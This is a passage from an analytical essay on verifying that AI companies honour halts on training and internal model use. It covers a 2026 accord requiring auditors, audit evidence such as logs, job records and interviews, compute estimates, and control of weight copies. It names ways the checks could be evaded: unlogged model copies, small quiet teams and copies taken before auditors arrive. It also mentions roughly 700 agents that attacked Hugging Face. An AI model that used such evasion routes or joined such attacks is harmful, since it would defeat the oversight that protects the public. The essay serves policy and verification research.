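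OpenAI says outside testing gives it extra evidence for deciding whether to deploy a model. This testing might not cover a model like Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never intended to release. But OpenAI has promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year.

### The White House Accord's auditors

That promise comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

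The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first ones. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the whole agreement as "nonbinding".

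The companies have until January to settle standards for their controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so they will be choosing auditors before anyone has agreed what the auditors should check. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter accreditation.

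If the auditors have to monitor internal models as well as public ones, they could give regulators a much better picture of internal use than the quarterly summaries do. They would also bring some outside scrutiny to companies that have no embedded evaluators. But confirming a training halt would require counting the company's chips, and an auditor could monitor model safety thoroughly without doing that.

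### What an audit would examine

Imagine that a government forbids a company to use a new model for anything except safety tests for 60 days, and sends auditors to check. They could draw on four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Which accounts sent requests to the model, and when | A second copy that runs without logging |
| Job records | Which chips ran the model, and what its agents started | Chips outside the main scheduling system, or research with a "safety" label |
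| Staff interviews | Whether people have used the model or seen its work | A small team that keeps quiet |
| Weight storage | Where each known copy is and who can open it | A copy somebody made before the auditors arrived |

Job records and access logs are more useful when auditors compare them. If the job records show that the model ran for 10,000 chip-hours, but the tests in the access log needed only 4,000, the company has to explain the other 6,000. Slow software could be an innocent explanation for the gap, as it can when inspectors account for a whole data centre. Auditors could also re-run some of the logged requests to check that the model named in the log answered them.

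Interviews work best at uncovering secret use of a model when many employees know about it. If ten people in a technical staff of 1,000 were using the forbidden model, fifteen randomly chosen interviews would have about a 14% chance of reaching one of them. Auditors would need to interview just over 200 people for a 90% chance, and the person they reached might lie. Auditors could improve their odds by concentrating on the teams that would benefit most from a stronger model.

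Past reviews relied on weaker evidence. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR thought at the time that these methods would not work against a developer who was trying to game the review. Searching logs directly, as an employee can, is much better than reading documents the company has chosen. But the company's engineers still run the logging system, and an evaluator searching the logs won't find activity that was never recorded.

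### Anthropic's delay of a model's internal deployment

Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one of its models. This kind of delay seems easy to verify with an employee's account. An embedded evaluator could check daily which models the company offers its staff, as a regulator with a customer's account can check that a withdrawn product is still off sale.

It is hard to confirm that an evaluator's access is "full". A dozen researchers might have permissions that the evaluator's account lacks, in which case the evaluator, like most employees, would see no new model. A regulator faces the same problem when a company secretly serves a few selected partners during a release halt. Companies do give out models in stages. Only a limited group at OpenAI had the long-running model that the company temporarily withdrew from its staff, and outsiders know about that only because OpenAI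 described it.

To check a partial deployment, the evaluator would need a list of everyone with access and a log of what they did. Some of that use would be legitimate, because a company that delays deployment to make a model safer has to run the model to test it. Testing alone will keep the company's chips busy and put thousands of requests in its logs. The evaluator would still have to judge whether an agent that rewrote part of the training code was being tested or being used for the company's own work.

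An evaluator with the same access could check Anthropic's delay in pretraining more easily, by looking for one very large job that shouldn't have started yet. No safety test would require the company to run that whole job early.

### Every copy of the model

Scher and Thiergart say inference is difficult to monitor because the verifier has to know about every copy of a model and watch all of them. If they are right, a halt on internal use could be harder to verify than a halt on training. How much harder depends on how much computing power a violation needs, what it looks like from outside, and how easily somebody can copy the weights.

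#### How much computing a violation needs

A trillion-weight model can run on 16 H100s. If it uses only a small part of its weights for each token, each chip might produce about 2,000 tokens a second, and 16 chips could support 640 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. This is a generous estimate, because agents on long tasks need extra memory. By the same arithmetic, the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August would need at least 750 chips. The table compares these with training runs at the example site of one million H100-equivalents, over 30 days:

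| Activity | H100-equivalents in use | Chip-hours | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 FLOP | 97,000 | 70 million | 10% |
| Training run of 10^24 FLOP | 970 | 700,000 | 0.1% |
| Internal use by 30,000 agents | At least 750 | At least 540,000 | At least 0.075% |
| One copy of the model, for up to 640 agents | 16 | 11,500 | 0.0016% |

How serious a violation is depends on why the government imposed the ban. If it wants to slow AI research, one copy shared by a few people matters much less than tens of thousands of agents. Hiding that many agents would mean hiding about as much computing as a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, though less than a hundredth as much as a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the government is worried about losing control of a model, even a single copy might be a serious violation. By this estimate, the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging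 Face could have run on about 18 chips.

#### What the violation looks like from outside

Telemetry and power meters have some chance of detecting training, but forbidden inference looks the same to them as permitted inference.

Some instruments might still help if the ban covers a particular model. A monitor trained on the power use of the permitted models could detect a model of a very different size, but it would probably miss a fine-tuned version of a permitted model. Shavit's weight snapshots would be more reliable if the chips were secure enough to take them.

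Neither method would work if the company is allowed to sell a model but not to use it for AI research. Both uses would run the same weights on the same chips, and would differ in who sent the request and why. A verifier could learn that only from records and people inside the company, but could find at least some training runs with a meter.

#### Copying the weights

A finished model is a file, and at one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up a terabyte, which a 25-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under six minutes. Whoever receives the copy can start using it the same day, whereas someone breaking a training halt still has to complete the whole training run.

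Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. A slow connection to the outside would give guards time to notice weights being copied out. At one megabyte a second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days. AI companies already want to protect their weights from thieves, so they might accept much of this without objecting.

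Security against model theft normally leaves the company in control, but here the company is the party being checked. The verifier would therefore have to share control of every connection out of the building and every storage drive that left it. This would have to begin before training finished, because a verifier who arrived later couldn't rule out an earlier copy. The company will also have saved checkpoints during training, and one from the last week may be almost as capable as the finished model.

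Scher and Thiergart also suggest training models to refuse requests that would break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A developer with the weights could also try to train the refusal away.

#### When employees would notice

The main argument that internal use is easier to check than training is that more people would know about it. A model is most useful to a company when many of its staff have it, and a thousand researchers can't all be relied on to keep quiet. Their use of the model would also leave evidence, since agents leave traces in the code they change and the experiments they launch. A pretraining run needs a much smaller group, but it also needs far more chips than a few researchers using a private copy.

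A ban on internal use therefore looks harder to verify than a training halt, unless the company breaks it on a scale that most of its staff would notice. Detecting a small team that uses one copy of the model depends almost entirely on whether evaluators were at the company before the model was finished and could see who had access to the weights. Six METR employees at one company are a start, but a government that wanted to restrict internal use across the industry would need such teams at every frontier developer, with a legal right to stay.
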